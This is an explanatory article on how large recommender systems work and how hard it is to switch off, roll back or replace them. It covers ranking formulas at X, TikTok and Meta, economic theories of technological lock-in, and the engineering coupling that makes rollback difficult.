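# Switching off, rolling back and replacing large recommender systems

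## What recommender systems do and what it means to reverse one

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user, usually by predicting how that user will respond to each one. The items may be posts, videos, songs, films or goods. Amazon deployed the first large and widely known online recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, while social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s. A recommender gives the company more freedom than a search engine does, because search results have to fit the words the user typed, while a recommendation can be almost any available item.

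A company can easily remove some parts of a large recommender system from its product, but not the parts that the whole service depends on.

### How a recommender works

Scoring every item for every user would take far too long, so large services work in stages. The opening stage, candidate generation, cuts the full stock down to a shortlist. At Pinterest, where users save images and links as "pins", the cut went from billions of pins to roughly 1,000, as *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reported. A common method turns each user and each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that users lie close to the items they are likely to want. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) writes the shortlist for a user *u* as

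C(u) = { i ∈ I : sim(f_u, f_i) ≥ τ }

where I is the whole stock, f_u and f_i are the embeddings of the user and the item, sim measures how close they are, and τ is a cut-off. A low cut-off lets in some junk, which later stages can discard. A high one loses good items for good, so engineers cast a wide net.

Ranking then scores the candidates and puts them in order. The score mostly reflects predicted engagement, which is measured use such as clicks, comments or viewing time. Companies care about revenue and about users coming back, but as the Knight First Amendment Institute explains, nobody can trace those outcomes to the choice of one post at one moment. Clicks and skips, by contrast, give immediate feedback on every item shown.

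X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of its code, which makes the arithmetic visible. X (2026) describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, that estimates the probability of each of some fifteen actions: that this user will like the post, reply to it, share it, linger on it, mute its author, report it and so on. A formula combines the estimates:

score = Σ weight_i × P(action_i)

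Actions that signal approval carry positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. It is a blogger's AI-assisted reading of a larger code release in August 2026, so its figures need some caution. With these weights, a post with invented probabilities of 10 per cent for a like, 2 per cent for a reply and 0.01 per cent for a report scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.023, or about 0.13, on those three terms. If the predicted chance of a report rises to 0.1 per cent, the score drops to about −0.08. The weights multiply predictions about one particular reader, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received.

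X applies rules before and after scoring. Beforehand, it removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts with muted keywords or from blocked accounts. Afterwards, it marks down repeat appearances by one author. On the same blogger's reading, an author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, the third keeps about 44 per cent, and no post keeps less than 25 per cent. A last check drops spam, deleted posts and gore. The system selects 50 posts and shows 35, so it has spares to replace any that the check removes. *Recommended Selves* (2026) notes that variety rules, such as the one on repeat authors, typically also serve longer-term engagement, though they may look like purely a concession to the user.

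The user then scrolls, and the service logs what happens. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves records on more than half a million videos. Engineers train the next version of the model on this log. The log contains responses only to items that earlier versions showed, which is one reason going back to an earlier state is harder than it sounds.

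Recommender systems are poor at predicting what individuals will like. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok they engage with only a little over 5 per cent. The systems are better at predicting what a large crowd or a small niche will like.

### Three settings

What a company can fall back on depends heavily on where the recommender sits.

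In a feed built on followed accounts, users choose which accounts supply the posts. Twitter worked almost purely this way until 2016, showing people what the accounts they followed had posted or shared. Adding a ranking model to such a feed changes the order of the posts but not which posts are included. The order still matters a great deal because few people reach the bottom. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 per cent of the posts in their feeds.

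TikTok's For You page selects videos by predicted interest, showing each one to people whose past behaviour suggests they will watch it. Users can follow creators, but this has little effect on what the page shows. Without the predictions, the page would have no list of chosen accounts to fall back on, or only a short one that the user has never relied on.

Facebook and Instagram began in the first setting and have moved most of the way to the second. The evidence comes from the US government's antitrust case against their owner, Meta, which the government lost in November 2025. According to the Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media*, figures presented at trial showed that in January 2025 users spent 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of the rest went to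 videos from strangers that a recommender had picked. X is somewhere between the two settings, since its For You feed ranks posts from followed accounts together with posts found by searching the whole platform. Bringing back the chronological feed would therefore change more on some platforms than on others, and on Instagram it would change more now than it would have in earlier years.

Shops and streaming services are a different case. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) separates open systems, where anybody can post, from curated ones, where items come from publishers, and closed ones, where the operator makes everything itself. Streaming catalogues are small compared with social media. Netflix had about 18,000 titles when it ran a public contest to improve its recommendations in 2006, while a large social platform has billions of posts. Amazon's early recommender listed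 what buyers of one product had also bought. A shop or film service without a recommender can still offer a search box, categories and a bestseller list. Customers who came to browse will notice the difference, though those who know what they want may hardly notice it.

### What there is to reverse

People who talk about turning off "the algorithm" may mean any of five things, from one number in a formula to the entire service.

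| What goes | What stays | What the user then sees |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking signal or weight | The model, the candidates, the log | Much the same feed in a different order |
| A model version | The log, the product, users' habits | A feed that another model has ordered |
| Personalisation | Selection and ranking, without the individual's data | Popular items, often by region or language |
| Recommendation as a whole | The service, its accounts and its content | Followed accounts in time order, categories, search |
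| The service | Rival services | Somebody else's app |

Companies often change weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed that Twitter had already updated its published weights once soon after releasing them in 2023. Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, one user's log of the code releases, lists four changes since August 2026 to one weight, the penalty for a predicted "not interested", which went from −43.2 to −55.72. Restoring the old number is a trivial edit, but the feed may not return to what it was, since users and creators may have changed their behavior in the meantime.

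A model version is hard to define because the stages have their own models. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, described one new model for retrieving posts that people are likely to read to the end and another for predicting how long they will look at a post. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* pointed out that his announcement did not establish whether every user had them yet. A company that wants last year's recommender back therefore has to restore a set of parts that worked together, along with the data each one needs.

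Personalisation is the use of data about an individual to choose what that individual sees. A platform can stop personalising and still recommend content. When TikTok announced an opt-out for users in the European Union, it told them, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today, that the For You feed would show popular videos from where they live and from around the world. Software still selects and orders those videos, but without using the viewer's interests.

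A company can switch off, roll back or replace a recommender system. A switch-off ends recommendation, for one user or for all, and puts something simpler in its place. A rollback returns to an earlier version of the model, the ranking rule or the product. Instagram rolled back some of its changes after users objected to its turn towards recommended content. A replacement puts a different recommender in the place of the current one while the service keeps running. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* describes a replacement at X, where code released in January 2026 showed a transformer in place of hand-written rules and older models. A switch-off needs only something else to show users. A rollback needs a working copy of the old version, which the company may not have kept, and a replacement needs a new system good enough to take over.

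### The fallback

An app that stops recommending items still has to show something in their place, which is called the fallback. No fallback is neutral, because any ordering rule, including newest first or most popular first, favors some items over others.

The company also decides how good the fallback is, and it may not want to make it attractive. In *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, Finland's public innovation fund, Sitra, judged that Snapchat had probably met its legal duty with a non-personalised feed that was about as bad as it could be, mixing friends' pictures with unfiltered posts. On Pinterest, Sitra found no way to switch recommendations off completely. Someone who tries such a feed and goes back to the personalised one has learned something about that feed, but little about how well they could live without a recommender.

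The best-known fallback is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. In a made-up example, a user follows 500 accounts that each post three times a day, and reads 200 posts in one evening sitting. The user therefore sees the newest 13 per cent of the day's 1,500 posts. If posts arrive evenly round the clock, these cover the last 3.2 hours and include nothing from the morning.

Real accounts post at different rates, so suppose that 50 of the 500 post 21 times a day and the other 450 post once, which keeps the total at 1,500. The 50 busy accounts supply 70 per cent of the posts and take about 140 of the 200 places. If posting times are random, a busy account has roughly a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the evening's reading and a quiet account has a 13 per cent chance, but a quiet account that posts only at breakfast never appears.

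A ranked feed also leaves out 1,300 posts, but different ones. It can move the sister's photograph to the top or apply a penalty like X's to an author who posts all day. Which omissions a user prefers is partly a matter of taste. Every comparison between a recommender and "no algorithm" compares two ways of choosing 200 posts out of 1,500, and its result depends on both.

A feed without followed accounts lacks even this fallback. Sorting it by time would show the newest uploads from strangers worldwide, most of them in languages the user cannot read and on subjects they do not care about. The remaining options are to rank posts by popularity within a country or language, or to have an editor select them. TikTok has separate Following and Friends feeds, which become chronological when a European user opts out of personalization, but a person who has spent years on For You may have little in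 them.

### One user or everybody

If one person turns personalisation off, the recommender keeps running for everyone else and still affects that person indirectly. For example, TikTok offers a list of popular videos as a fallback, but those videos are popular in large part because the personalised feed delivered them to other people. If every user opted out at once, the list would have to draw on views that the list itself had produced, and nobody can predict from today's opt-outs which videos would then become most popular.

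Creators respond to the majority too. They make what the recommender distributes, and one reader's settings will not change that.

The same problem limits experiments. The cleanest way for a company to learn what a feature does to an individual is to withhold it from a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with the rest. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) points out that people in a control group are never isolated from the recommender's indirect effects, because the choices of treated users still reach them. Such a trial may therefore violate the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires that one person's outcome not depend on which treatment other people got. It can estimate what happens to a person who loses the recommender while their friends keep it, but it provides much less evidence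 about what happens when everybody on the platform loses it.

Bans and outages affect everybody, but they remove the whole service, so users go elsewhere, often to another recommender. The court in the Meta case examined several such episodes. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) reports the court's conclusion that people who cannot use Facebook or Instagram turn first to TikTok and YouTube, and vice versa.

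### Four tests

Four questions settle how reversible a given recommender is, and the answers need not agree.

Reversing a change to a weight is nearly always technically possible. Restoring an old model depends on whether the company kept the model, the data it ran on and the other components it worked with. Switching off recommendation entirely depends on what the feed can show instead. It is feasible in a feed of followed accounts, but close to meaningless in a feed that never had followed accounts.

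A company that reverses a recommender system may lose viewing time and advertising revenue, and it has to pay the engineers who do the work. Users may get a duller feed or spend more effort finding what they want. Creators who built an audience through recommendation can lose it overnight without having had any say in the decision.

A European TikTok user can turn off personalisation for their own account because EU law requires the company to offer the choice. Only the company can turn it off for everybody, unless a court or a government forces it to. Companies also hold much of this power through default settings. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported in August 2026 that X shows the For You feed when people open the app. Users who never change a setting have therefore, in effect, left the decision to X.

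A residual effect is a change in users, data or markets that outlasts the system that caused it. If X deleted its ranking model, it would still have a log of how users responded to the posts the model had selected, and those selections would influence any successor trained on the log. Users would also still follow the accounts they first found through For You.

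## Economic theory: why an established technology can be hard to abandon

Economists and scholars of technology policy have several theories of why a society may keep a technology even after finding reasons to give it up. Most of these theories date from the 1970s and 1980s and deal with cars, power stations and machinery. They apply only partly to a recommender, which is software that one company owns and can change overnight.

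### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University in England, gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now that the damage is easy to see, the car is very hard to change. Collingridge argued that this happens because other technologies grow up around a successful one, so anyone who wants to change it has to change them too.

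Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than expect better forecasting to solve this problem. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake comes to light quickly, does little damage in the meantime and costs little to undo. According to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he recommended keeping several technical options available, building many small units instead of a few huge ones, and choosing low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. They also list the warning signs he found in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

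A recommender does well on some of these points, because an engineer can change a weight in minutes and a company can try a new model on 1 per cent of users before releasing it to the rest. Mistakes are harder to find. A rise in clicks shows up the same day, but an effect on users' mood or politics may take years to appear and will have many other possible causes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on how the dilemma has worked out in practice, reports that risks have been harder to manage when they depend strongly on how people respond to an innovation. Most of the risks critics see in recommenders are of this kind.

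Croy's objection to Collingridge is that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can tell early on how much to spend. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution, because the means of monitoring did not exist. A developer cannot spend the whole budget on catching errors, which may turn out to be trivial. Croy therefore wanted some of the alternatives under development to be easy to correct, but not necessarily all of them. The objection is somewhat weaker for recommenders, because a company can estimate fairly well what it costs to keep an older version running, though it still cannot estimate the cost of a harm it has not discovered.

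### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a series of ordinary choices alone could entrench a technology. He developed the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the well-known version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they come in random order. Each user picks whichever is better for them at that moment and keeps it for good. Both technologies improve with use, so every earlier adopter of a technology adds an amount s to its value for the next person. For a user who prefers B by a margin m,

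value of A − value of B = s × (n_A − n_B) − m

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. The user takes A if the result is positive, which happens once A's lead exceeds m/s. With m = 10 and s = 0.5, that is a lead of 20. Beyond it, users who prefer B choose A too, and the lead can only grow. This is lock-in: leaving the technology costs more than staying with it, even if the alternative would have been as good or better.

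Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a formal restatement, treats it as a case of the gambler's ruin problem. If the users who prefer A also do so by 10, each technology has an even chance of winning, and one of them gets 21 ahead after 441 arrivals on average. This result depends on s being positive. When technologies get worse with use, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, new users turn to whichever technology is behind, so the two share the market.

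Once A has a large lead, drawing users back to B is expensive. At a lead of 100, a user who prefers B still gets 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 more from A, so it costs 40 to bring that user back to B, and an offer of 30 would not change their choice. Paying 40 to every such newcomer would only keep the lead roughly where it is, because users who prefer A would continue to arrive, and they would want 60. A sponsor who paid everyone slightly more than 60 would win them all, and after about 120 of them B would keep pulling ahead without help. Arthur concluded that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance has very little room for error, because small subsidies fail and large ones drive out the technology that was ahead.

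The winner may also be the worse technology. Arthur made this point with a second set of payoffs, the same for every user, which Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces. These are some of the values:

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first user takes A, because it gives 10 and B gives only 4. That makes A slightly better, so everyone afterwards takes it too. After ninety adoptions, A gives the next user 19, but B would have given 31 if those ninety users had adopted it instead.

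Arthur assumed that users choose once, that nobody owns either technology, and that a user's payoff depends only on earlier choices. Social apps fit these assumptions poorly. People can use both TikTok and Instagram within five minutes, and each app is owned by a company that decides how the app works.

### Recommender or platform

A large service can become more valuable as it gains users, creators, advertisers and data on users' behaviour. Of these, only the data belongs mainly to the recommender.

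*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) starts from the observation that a platform's quality for each user depends on how many others it has attracted, because their behaviour supplies the data. More users should improve the recommendations, which should attract more users. An older paper, *The Consumer Product Selection Process in an Internet Age*, examined whether this would turn recommendation databases into natural monopolies. Tastes in films, restaurants and holidays are related, so a database that covers all of them should work better than one that covers only films. But one firm may struggle to cover everything well, and customers may divide their purchases among several firms to protect their privacy.

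Some economists doubt that the data loop is strong, because each extra record teaches a system less than the one before. *Competing Bandits* (2020) argues that this doubt is based on a firm learning on its own. A firm that competes while it learns has to try out uncertain options on its users, and some of them leave for a rival, so the firm loses data it needed to catch up. In simulations, *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) found that even a small head start in data led to a large gap in market share, whereas earlier work without competition had found that a little more data made little difference. These results are about simplified firms and do not measure the advantage that TikTok or YouTube has, but they give a reason to expect that replacing a recommender from outside will be harder than the diminishing value of data suggests.

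The other three sources depend more on the platform. People who joined Facebook because their friends were there would still find them there under a chronological feed. Advertisers would stay as long as the audience did. A creator with a million followers on Instagram can reach many of them without a recommender, but a newcomer to TikTok has hardly any way to find viewers except through the For You page.

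The Santa Fe Institute's page on W. Brian Arthur's work mentions Facebook and Myspace as rivals in a market where an early lead can bring dominance. This example of lock-in concerns competition between platforms, not between ways of ordering posts. Myspace was also the larger network before Facebook overtook it, so the example shows at least as well that a lead can be lost.

Lock-in to a platform may even make it easier for the company to switch its recommender off, because users whose friends are on the service will put up with a duller feed for longer than users who came only for the videos. The company's main worry would be that, if it acted alone, some users would move to rival apps that still recommend. It may therefore keep a recommender that it would give up if its rivals did too. Users can be in a similar position, each staying because the others do, and economists have tested for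 this kind of collective trap in experiments with TikTok and Instagram users.

### The case against lasting lock-in

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that markets seldom stay stuck with an inferior technology. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that past choices often affect later ones, but say that in many cases this does no harm because the chosen path was as good as any other. In other cases, people later discover a better path that they could not have known about when they chose. The market has failed only if a better path was feasible, somebody could have known about it, and people still did not take it. They call this third-degree path dependence and argue that economists have made it seem common by pointing to examples of the harmless kinds.

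They argue mainly that anyone who can get people to adopt a superior technology can profit from it. In the table above, suppose that each payoff holds for ten users. A hundred people would then receive 1,450 in total if they all chose A, and 1,750 if they all chose B. An owner of B could pay 6 to each of the first ten users and 3 to each of the next ten, a total of 90. By then B would be as attractive as an untried A, and from the thirtieth adoption onwards the owner could charge for the difference. The owner of A could also offer subsidies, but would have less to gain. For the worse technology to win, users must consider only their own next payoff, and anybody who knows better must fail to make money from it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this combination rare. They have also disputed the evidence for the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. In *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*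 (2013), they note that theories of lock-in soon appeared in antitrust cases, above all the one against Microsoft.

Puffert answers that the people in these cases usually lacked foresight. A market can settle on technology A while suppliers and users still believe that A will stay ahead, and later correcting the choice is too expensive for anyone. Liebowitz and Margolis would not count that as a market failure, but society still has the worse technology. Puffert adds that their categories don't cover who gains and who loses.

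In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), the economic historian Paul David accuses the sceptics of circular reasoning. They assume that if a better arrangement existed, someone would have profited from it, and conclude that the present one must be about as good as possible. David argues that what benefits each person in the circumstances they have inherited may differ from what would benefit everyone together.

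Both sides are partly right about recommenders. Arthur's model leaves out the technology's owner, but recommenders have one. If Meta could earn more by turning its recommenders off, it would not need to persuade users one by one, because it could change every feed at once. Liebowitz and Margolis would infer that the company keeps recommending because it is profitable, which seems likely. But that does not mean users are better off. If the company gains from a system its users would rather be without, the obstacle to removing it is a conflict of interest, which Arthur's model does little to explain.

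David also reports an objection from another economic historian, Deirdre McCloskey, that proving increasing returns exist does not show how large their effects are. He asked why only one side should have to produce numbers, since the sceptics had not shown that the losses were small. He added that measuring such a loss means simulating an economy that took the other path, and he doubted that this was the best use of historians' time. That is a fair defence of his research, but it does not establish how large the effects are.

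Arthur's formula has the same gap. The lead that tips the market is 20 users if s is 0.5 and 2,000 users if s is 0.005, and the theory doesn't show which figure is closer for a recommender. If more data stops helping beyond some point, s falls to zero for that source, and Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market when their returns level off. A company or researcher has to measure how much worse the service gets, and how many people leave, when the recommender is removed.

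### What a way back is worth

A company can ask what it should pay to avoid lock-in even if it doesn't know how likely lock-in is. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar choice about wild land, which a developer can build on now or later but cannot restore. They found that leaving the land alone has an extra value if people may learn more about its worth in the meantime. This extra value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step cannot be undone, and there is a chance to learn, but it does not depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates it to a later theory of business investment, in which a firm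 can gain by waiting before it spends money it cannot recover.

Suppose that a company wants to replace its chronological feed with a recommender, which will bring a benefit of 10 in the first year. In the second year there is an 80 per cent chance that it brings another 10, and a 20 per cent chance that it proves harmful and costs 30. If the company scraps the old feed and cannot return to it, the expected value over two years is

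10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 12

If the company keeps the old feed in working order, it can switch back when it discovers the harm at the end of the first year. The expected value is then

10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 18

The company should pay at most the difference of 6 to keep the old feed available. In this example, waiting is a worse precaution than keeping the old feed. If the company delayed the launch for a year and the facts came out anyway, it would expect only 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is less than it would get from launching without being able to return to the old feed.

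The value of 6 depends on some generous assumptions. If the company has only an even chance of noticing the harm in time, the option to switch back is worth 3. If switching back also costs 10, and half of the harm remains after the recommender is removed, the value drops to 0.2 × 0.5 × (30 − 15 − 10) = 0.5. A company that keeps an old model on a server but has no means of detecting harm therefore gains very little from keeping it.

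The value of a way back to the company also depends on who is harmed. If the harm falls on users while the company goes on earning its 10, the company has no financial reason to switch back and would not pay for the option. Collingridge would have objected for a different reason, because he thought that people deciding about new technologies usually cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. Without those probabilities the exact figure means little, but a way back is still worth more when harm shows early and does not linger.

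### Could recommenders fix a society's values?

*Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*, a post by alfielamerton that also appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that recommenders could do much greater harm by helping to hold a society's beliefs in place for a very long time. The post uses "lock-in" more broadly than economists do, to mean any feature of the world, usually a bad one, that stays stable for long. It focuses on the risk of an ideology that protects itself by disabling criticism. In its example, a user called Alice slightly prefers blue to green and so engages more with blue posts. Her feed fills up with blue posts, some of them extreme, until she prefers blue more strongly than before and has half forgotten what green was like.

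Getting from Alice to a society with frozen values takes several steps. Recommenders must favour what engages people over what they would want on reflection. Feeds must narrow, and the narrower feeds must change what people believe. Those changes must push most of society in the same direction, and the result must outlast the system that produced it.

The claim about engagement is the best supported, since ranking formulas like X's mostly reward engagement. The post also suggests that anti-rational ideas do especially well under such a formula. That may be true of some of them, but the post gives no measurements.

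The evidence that feeds become narrower is mixed. *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (2015) applied recommendation repeatedly to a network of users and items, and attention became concentrated on a few items. But everybody seeing the same hits is close to the opposite of Alice's own feed narrowing to blue. The post cites reviews that found filter bubbles, but it reports conflicting research on extreme content. One study it cites found that YouTube amplified such content and that Reddit and Gab did not. A later one found that YouTube did not, possibly because the company had changed its recommender in 2019. If so, this is evidence against lock-in, because a company changed its recommender and the problem shrank.

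Alice's change of mind is invented. In real data, people with strong views also choose content that suits them, so a match between feed and opinion does not show which came first. Only a randomised experiment could settle that, and the post cites none.

Even if feeds do change minds, personalisation pulls people in different directions. Alice's neighbour, who began with a slight preference for green, gets a green feed. The likely outcome is two stubborn camps, which is also bad but doesn't put one ideology in control. For blue to win everywhere, beliefs would need something like Arthur's s, with each convert making the next more likely even among people who started out green. This is possible because people do conform to those around them, but the recommender would then be speeding up a process driven mostly by conformity.

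Persistence is the weakest part of the argument. Companies often change their weights and models, and users move to new apps. An ideology that depended on one ranking formula would have to survive every revision of it. It could if its supporters controlled the platforms or the state, but then the recommender would be a tool of people who already held power. This seems the more plausible danger, and the post comes close to describing it when it warns against remedies that suppress disagreement or put content under one central authority.

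Some people will take the argument seriously even if the loss is very unlikely, because it would be so large. On the scale of the earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 30,000 is an expected loss of 30, which is more than the recommender could earn in its two years. At one in a million, the expected loss is 0.03, which the company could ignore, but nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two probabilities.

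## Engineering records: what is connected to a recommender and how a version is rolled back

A company's recommender is a large collection of models, programs and databases that depend on one another, although economic models treat it as one thing that people adopt or abandon. Engineers call this coupling, meaning that a change to one component changes or breaks another. Coupling is the main technical reason a company may struggle to remove a recommender or go back to last year's version.

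### How components become coupled

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt in 1992. A shortcut in code saves time now but makes later changes slower, much as a borrower pays interest. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues based on their experience at Google, argues that machine learning adds debts of its own. A model's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code, and the usual tools for tracing connections in code do not work for data.

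The central principle of "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model predicts clicks from an author's popularity and from the number of the user's friends who liked the post. Popular authors also get more likes from friends, so the model divides the credit between the two inputs. If engineers remove popularity and retrain the model, it will rely more on friends' likes, and some posts will move up or down for no obvious reason. Changing settings, or the way engineers sample the training data, can have the same effect.

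A correction cascade begins when a team needs a model slightly different from an existing one and, to save time, trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. For example, the first model might overestimate the chance of a like by one percentage point, and the second learns to subtract that point. If engineers then fix the first model, the second still subtracts the point, and the final estimate is one point too low. When several corrections are stacked, improving any one model can make the whole system worse.

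An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's operators knowing. For example, a team working to a deadline may find useful scores in a log file and build on them. Hidden feedback loops are even harder to find, because the systems affect each other through users' behavior. If one program chooses the products on a page and another chooses the reviews, changing the products affects which reviews people click, and the second program then learns from those clicks.

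A rollback is also a change, so it can cause any of these problems. It is harder to say how much trouble they cause in practice, because Sculley and colleagues gave examples rather than measurements and acknowledged that technical debt has no strict unit.

### The scale at Meta

At the beginning of 2023, Instagram had on the order of ten models running on graphics processors, according to the summary of a talk at @Scale, a conference series for engineers. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reported that it had more than 1,000 models of all kinds by 2025. They rank posts, videos and comments, identify important notifications and suggest whom to tag in a picture. Each of these tasks has several stages of selection, and engineers constantly test variants at every stage. Ten tasks with three stages each and thirty variants per stage would make 900 models.

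For a time, nobody at Instagram had a complete list of the models it ran. Some teams kept their own records and others kept none. When a model failed, the engineer on call had to find its owner and ask what it did. If the model was an experiment serving a few users, the engineer could end it and send those users back to the main model, which Meta calls the baseline. A fault in the baseline was more serious because nobody could "just turn it off".

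Meta therefore built a registry that records each model's purpose and importance. Anyone who wanted to switch off Instagram's recommender would first need such an inventory. It might not reveal undeclared systems that use the models' scores, because it lists only the models.

In *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (@Scale, 2025), Meta's engineers described how updates are sent to 20,000 models across the company. Some of the models are tens of terabytes in size, and they run in millions of containers, which are isolated software environments.

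### What else depends on the ranker

Advertising has its own large models. Meta (2025) described one called GEM, which it trained on thousands of graphics processors to improve ads on Instagram and Facebook. Meta (2026) described another that had run on Instagram since late 2025 and raised purchases and other actions advertisers want by 3 per cent among the users it targeted. Meta could put every post in time order and still personalise the ads, but users who lost interest sooner would see fewer of them. If Instagram showed one ad for every five posts, a user who read 200 posts would see 40 ads, and one who stopped after 150 would see 30. The ad models would then also have fewer responses to learn from. Engineers would not find this connection by searching the code, because it runs through users' behaviour.

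Notifications could depend on the ranker more directly. A notification team might send an alert whenever the feed model gives a post at least a 2 per cent chance of a comment. If a replacement model ranks posts equally well but gives probabilities half as high, most of the alerts would stop. Sculley and colleagues warned about such fixed thresholds, which engineers set by hand for one model and forget when the model changes.

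Search and recommendation can also share records. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that infers a user's interests, lists them in ordinary words and lets the user edit the list. If a user adds "painting", the system looks for videos with a text query, as a search engine would, and by comparing embeddings. Four parts of Instagram and Facebook use the list. Meta could stop using it in one feed fairly easily, but deleting it would affect all four.

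Ranking also demotes posts that a platform does not want to delete. X lowers a post's score when it predicts a high chance that users will report it. If X switched to a chronological feed, its final check for spam and gore would still work, but posts likely to be reported would appear in time order with everything else.

The company might have a separate model for spotting harmful posts that could keep running after the ranker is removed, but the company would need another way to act on the model's results. It could remove every suspect post, including harmless ones the model had wrongly flagged. It could also treat suspect posts as a few hours older than they are, though the feed would then no longer be strictly chronological. For the reader in the earlier example, whose 200 posts reach back 3.2 hours, a four-hour penalty would hide such a post completely.

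An experiment at Meta gives some idea of how much demotion adds to filtering. Instagram already filtered out posts in the exact categories that users had asked to see less of. When it also moved similar posts down the ranking, 11.8 per cent fewer of the unwanted topics reappeared on the same day, and 24 per cent fewer at 28 days. The experiment covered topics that users disliked rather than harmful material, but the mechanism is similar. Switching off the ranking while keeping the filter would lose that improvement.

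### Removing one layer at a time

The CLEAR paper also reports a rare published experiment in removing parts of a live recommender. Meta randomly assigned Instagram users to five groups and removed the layers that serve newly added interests one by one across the groups, so that the first group kept them all and the last had none. The main measure was whether at least one video matching a new interest appeared on the day the user added it.

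| Order of removal | Layer | Further loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extra weight in ranking for the new interest | 8.7 |
| 2 | Places reserved near the top of the feed | 11.1 |
| 3 | Filtering and suppression of unwanted topics | None measurable |
| 4 | A dedicated search for matching videos | 13.7 |
| | All layers | 33.5 |

The paper makes clear that these figures hold only for this order of removal, so they do not show that the dedicated search matters most. An invented example with two layers explains why. Suppose 80 per cent of new interests get a matching video with both layers on, 60 per cent with only the search, 50 per cent with only the reserved places, and 45 per cent with neither.

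| Removed first | Loss from removing reserved places | Loss from removing the search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved places | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| The search | 5 | 30 | 35 |

Reserved places contribute much less once the search has stopped supplying videos to fill them. The order in which the layers are switched off therefore changes the share of the effect credited to each, but not the total. A common remedy is to average over all possible orders, which here gives 12.5 points to the reserved places and 22.5 to the search. With four layers, this would have required Meta to test up to 16 combinations instead of five.

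The results differed again on a second measure, whether a match appeared among the first 16 videos, where the three layers that made a difference each accounted for 12 to 13 points.

The zero for filtering should also be read with care, because the experiment counted wanted videos and could hardly detect the effect of a layer that removes unwanted ones. An engineer who relied only on this measure could switch off the suppression of unwanted topics and see no harm.

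The ordinary recommender ran throughout and sometimes found a matching video by itself, but Meta did not publish how often. Across Instagram, 79.6 per cent of new interests got a match on the same day, by a slightly different definition, so subtracting 33.5 points gives a rough estimate of 46 per cent. The experiment therefore measured the added value of serving people's stated interests while the ordinary recommender was still working.

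In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Netflix engineers Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimate how much viewing the service would lose if it dropped a single title or row of titles and the recommender put the next best thing in its place. Their estimates for rows accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation in the results of 11 experiments in which Netflix removed rows. A popular film with a close substitute may be worth little on this measure.

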